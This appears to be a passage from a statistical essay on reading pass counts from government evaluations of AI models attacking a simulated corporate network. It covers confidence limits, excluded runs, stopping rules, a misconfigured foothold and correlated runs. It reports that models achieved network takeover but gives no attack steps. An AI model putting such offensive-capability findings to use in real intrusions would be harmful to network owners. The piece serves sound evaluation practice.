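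If the runs were independent, 12 of 12 would put GPT-6.2 Astra's p above about 74%, and 11 of 11 would put GPT-6 Astra's above about 72%. These counts can't separate the two models, but they do separate both from GPT-5.6 Sol, even if we don't know how many attempts Sol had. Two failures against 12 successes in 12 runs would give a p-value of 0.01. The upper limit on Sol's p depends on the number of attempts, and would be 52% after five failures and 26% after twelve.

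Both Astra models scored 100%, partly because AISI gave them enough time, but they differed in how long they took. GPT-6 Astra's median time was 2.8 times GPT-6.2 Astra's, and its median cost was 2.6 times as high. With a 20-hour limit, at least six of GPT-6 Astra's eleven successes would have been failures, while GPT-6.2 Astra would have kept at least six of its twelve.

These medians summarize only 11 and 12 runs, and the running times in the two groups could overlap considerably. A rank test on the individual times would show how easily chance could produce the gap. Shared conditions can also affect running time more than success, because one slow week at the provider could lengthen every run without making any fail. A slow server affects cost less, although the price per token may differ between the models.

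### Leaving out an unfinished run

GPT-6 Astra's record is 11 of 11 if the interrupted run is left out and 11 of 12 if it counts as a failure. The lower limit on p is 72% in the first case and 62% in the second. Counting the run as a success would raise the limit to 74%. Reporting the interrupted run lets readers see that the choice makes little difference here. It would matter much more if faults had ended six of the twelve runs and the other six had succeeded. The lower limit would then be 54% with the interrupted runs left out, but only 21% with them counted as failures.

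Leaving out a run is legitimate if it ended for a reason unrelated to how it was going or would have gone. A power cut usually qualifies. A failure the agent caused, such as a full disk or a crashed simulated network, does not, and agents that attack a network may well break parts of it. According to Thesis9, the fault in the twelfth run was unrelated to the test.

Random faults can still distort the count if successful and failed runs last different lengths of time. Suppose p is 0.5, successes take 15 hours, and failures continue to a limit of 100 hours. If the equipment has a 1% chance of breaking down in each hour, 86% of the would-be successes finish but only 37% of the would-be failures do. Counting only finished runs therefore gives a success rate of about 70%, 20 points above p, even though nobody excluded a run because of its result.

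The Kaplan–Meier method handles such cases better. Whichever method evaluators choose, they should set the rule for excluding runs before anyone sees the results. Otherwise they may be tempted to look for a technical fault in a run that failed and overlook the same fault in one that passed.

### Stopping rules

The interval for 3 of 10 also depends on why the evaluator stopped at ten. The exact interval of 7% to 65% assumes the number of runs was fixed in advance. Suppose instead that the evaluator planned to continue until the third success, which came on the tenth run. The lower limit stays at 7%, because needing ten runs or fewer for three successes is the same event as getting at least three successes in ten runs. The upper limit falls to 60%, because at that success rate there is a 2.5% chance of needing ten runs or more, which means getting at most two successes in the first nine.

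The Bayesian interval is 11% to 61% under both rules, because the results multiply the prior by the same factor, p³(1 − p)⁷. Bayesians consider this an advantage, since the evaluator's private intentions don't affect the conclusion. But this property protects only readers who get the full record and use a sensible prior, and most readers look at the raw percentage.

A stopping rule can distort that percentage badly. If an evaluator tests a system with p = 0.3, makes at least two runs and at most ten, and stops as soon as at least half of the runs so far have succeeded, they would report a success rate of 50% or higher 59% of the time. With ten runs fixed in advance, that would happen 15% of the time.

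Perfect counts are less sensitive to the stopping rule. An evaluator who planned to stop at the first failure, or after twelve runs if there was none, would still see twelve successes with probability p¹², so the lower limit of 74% holds. Each of the Astra models had twelve starts on Zero Energy, which suggests that the number was chosen in advance.

### The misconfigured starting point

Zero Energy also had an error in its network setup, which gave the models access to internal systems that they should have had to reach on their own. The models still had no login credentials, but AISI says that they in effect started from "assumed compromise", as though an attacker had already gained a foothold.

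Because this flaw is constant across runs, it doesn't make them dependent, but it does change what they estimate. The 74% limit applies to taking over the network from the easier starting point. From the intended one, a model would first have to break in. If it managed that in half of its attempts, its success rate for the whole task would be about 50% at most, even if it always succeeded once inside. The twelve successes from inside the network don't measure how often a model can break in, and more runs from the same starting point wouldn't either.

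The mistake strengthens the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt despite the extra access and would presumably have done no better without it. The comparison between models is fair in this respect if they all had the same advantage, though an easier task makes it more likely that two good models will both score 100%.

Thesis9 reports that AISI's next version will test the two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with a foothold. Each will then have its own clearly defined success probability. Other fixed features of the setup also limit the result. For example, AISI turned off a built-in Windows protection because it worked badly on the virtual machines, and the network had no cloud services or real users. How far the result extends to other networks is a separate question about generalizing from one task.

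### Twelve successes with a shared cause

The limits so far assume that the runs were independent, and the test dates give some reason to question that. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. Six of its runs must have taken at least 15.4 hours each, and the other six at least 5.3 hours each. Together the runs took at least 124 hours, but four days contain only 96, so some of them overlapped. Because all twelve took place in such a short period, they may have shared servers, network equipment or a build of the model software.

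The beta-binomial model shows how correlation within a session could make a perfect count more likely. Suppose the average success rate across sessions is 0.8. Twelve independent runs all succeed with probability 0.8¹², or 7%. If the twelve runs instead share a session, and the intraclass correlation by session is 0.2, the beta distribution has parameters 3.2 and 0.8. The first run still succeeds with probability 0.8, but each success makes it more likely that the session is a good one. After one success, the second run succeeds with probability 4.2/5, or 0.84. After two, the third succeeds with probability 5.2/6, or 0.87, and after eleven, the twelfth succeeds with probability 0.95. Multiplying the twelve probabilities gives a 28% chance that every run succeeds.

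| Correlation by session | Chance of 12 of 12 if the average success rate is 0.8 | Lower limit on the average success rate after 12 of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 74% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 72% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 28% | 48% |

The last column applies the same 2.5% standard and assumes that all twelve runs belong to one session. For conditions like those of November 10 to 13, the limit is still 74%. For the average over other weeks and other servers, it could be as low as 48% with a correlation of 0.2. A reader can't determine from the twelve results which row to use. A correlation near the 0.0007 that Bay and Yearick measured on mathematics questions would barely change the limit, but the correlation for an agent working on a network for 15 hours could be much higher.

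Correlation between runs weakens some conclusions much more than others. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range from the easier starting point, so it can certainly do so, and a shared server is unlikely to explain why it always succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Correlation casts more doubt on a precise success rate, and on a comparison as close as 3 of 10 with 6 of 10, especially if each count came from a separate session.

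### What to publish with a pass count

A reader can make these judgments only with some facts that the count leaves out. An evaluator who publishes a pass count should state the following:

- How many runs were planned, started and excluded, with the reason for each exclusion. This should cover abandoned configurations as well. If an evaluator tries five prompts that all have p = 0.3 and publishes only the best result, there is a 22% chance that it will be 6 of 10 or better.
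- The stopping rule, and whether anyone changed it after seeing results.
- The dates and start times of the runs, and the order of the successes and failures. Without the order, nobody can check for drift or carry-over.
- What the evaluator reset between runs, and what stayed in place, such as caches, accounts and stored files.
- Which runs overlapped, and which shared a machine, a simulated network or a provider.
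- The budget in tokens, time or money, and how many runs reached it.

The budget is particularly important to explain if it differs between runs. AISI disclosed that only some of the older models' runs on "The Last Ones" went beyond 10 million tokens, but readers would also want to know how it chose those runs. If it continued only the most promising ones, the averages beyond that point would be too high.

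Most of this fits into a table with one row per run, listing when it started, where it ran, what resources it used, how far it got and why it ended. The table for Zero Energy's two Astra models would have 24 rows. Readers could use it to recalculate the intervals with the interrupted run counted either way, compare the solving times with a rank test, and see which runs overlapped.
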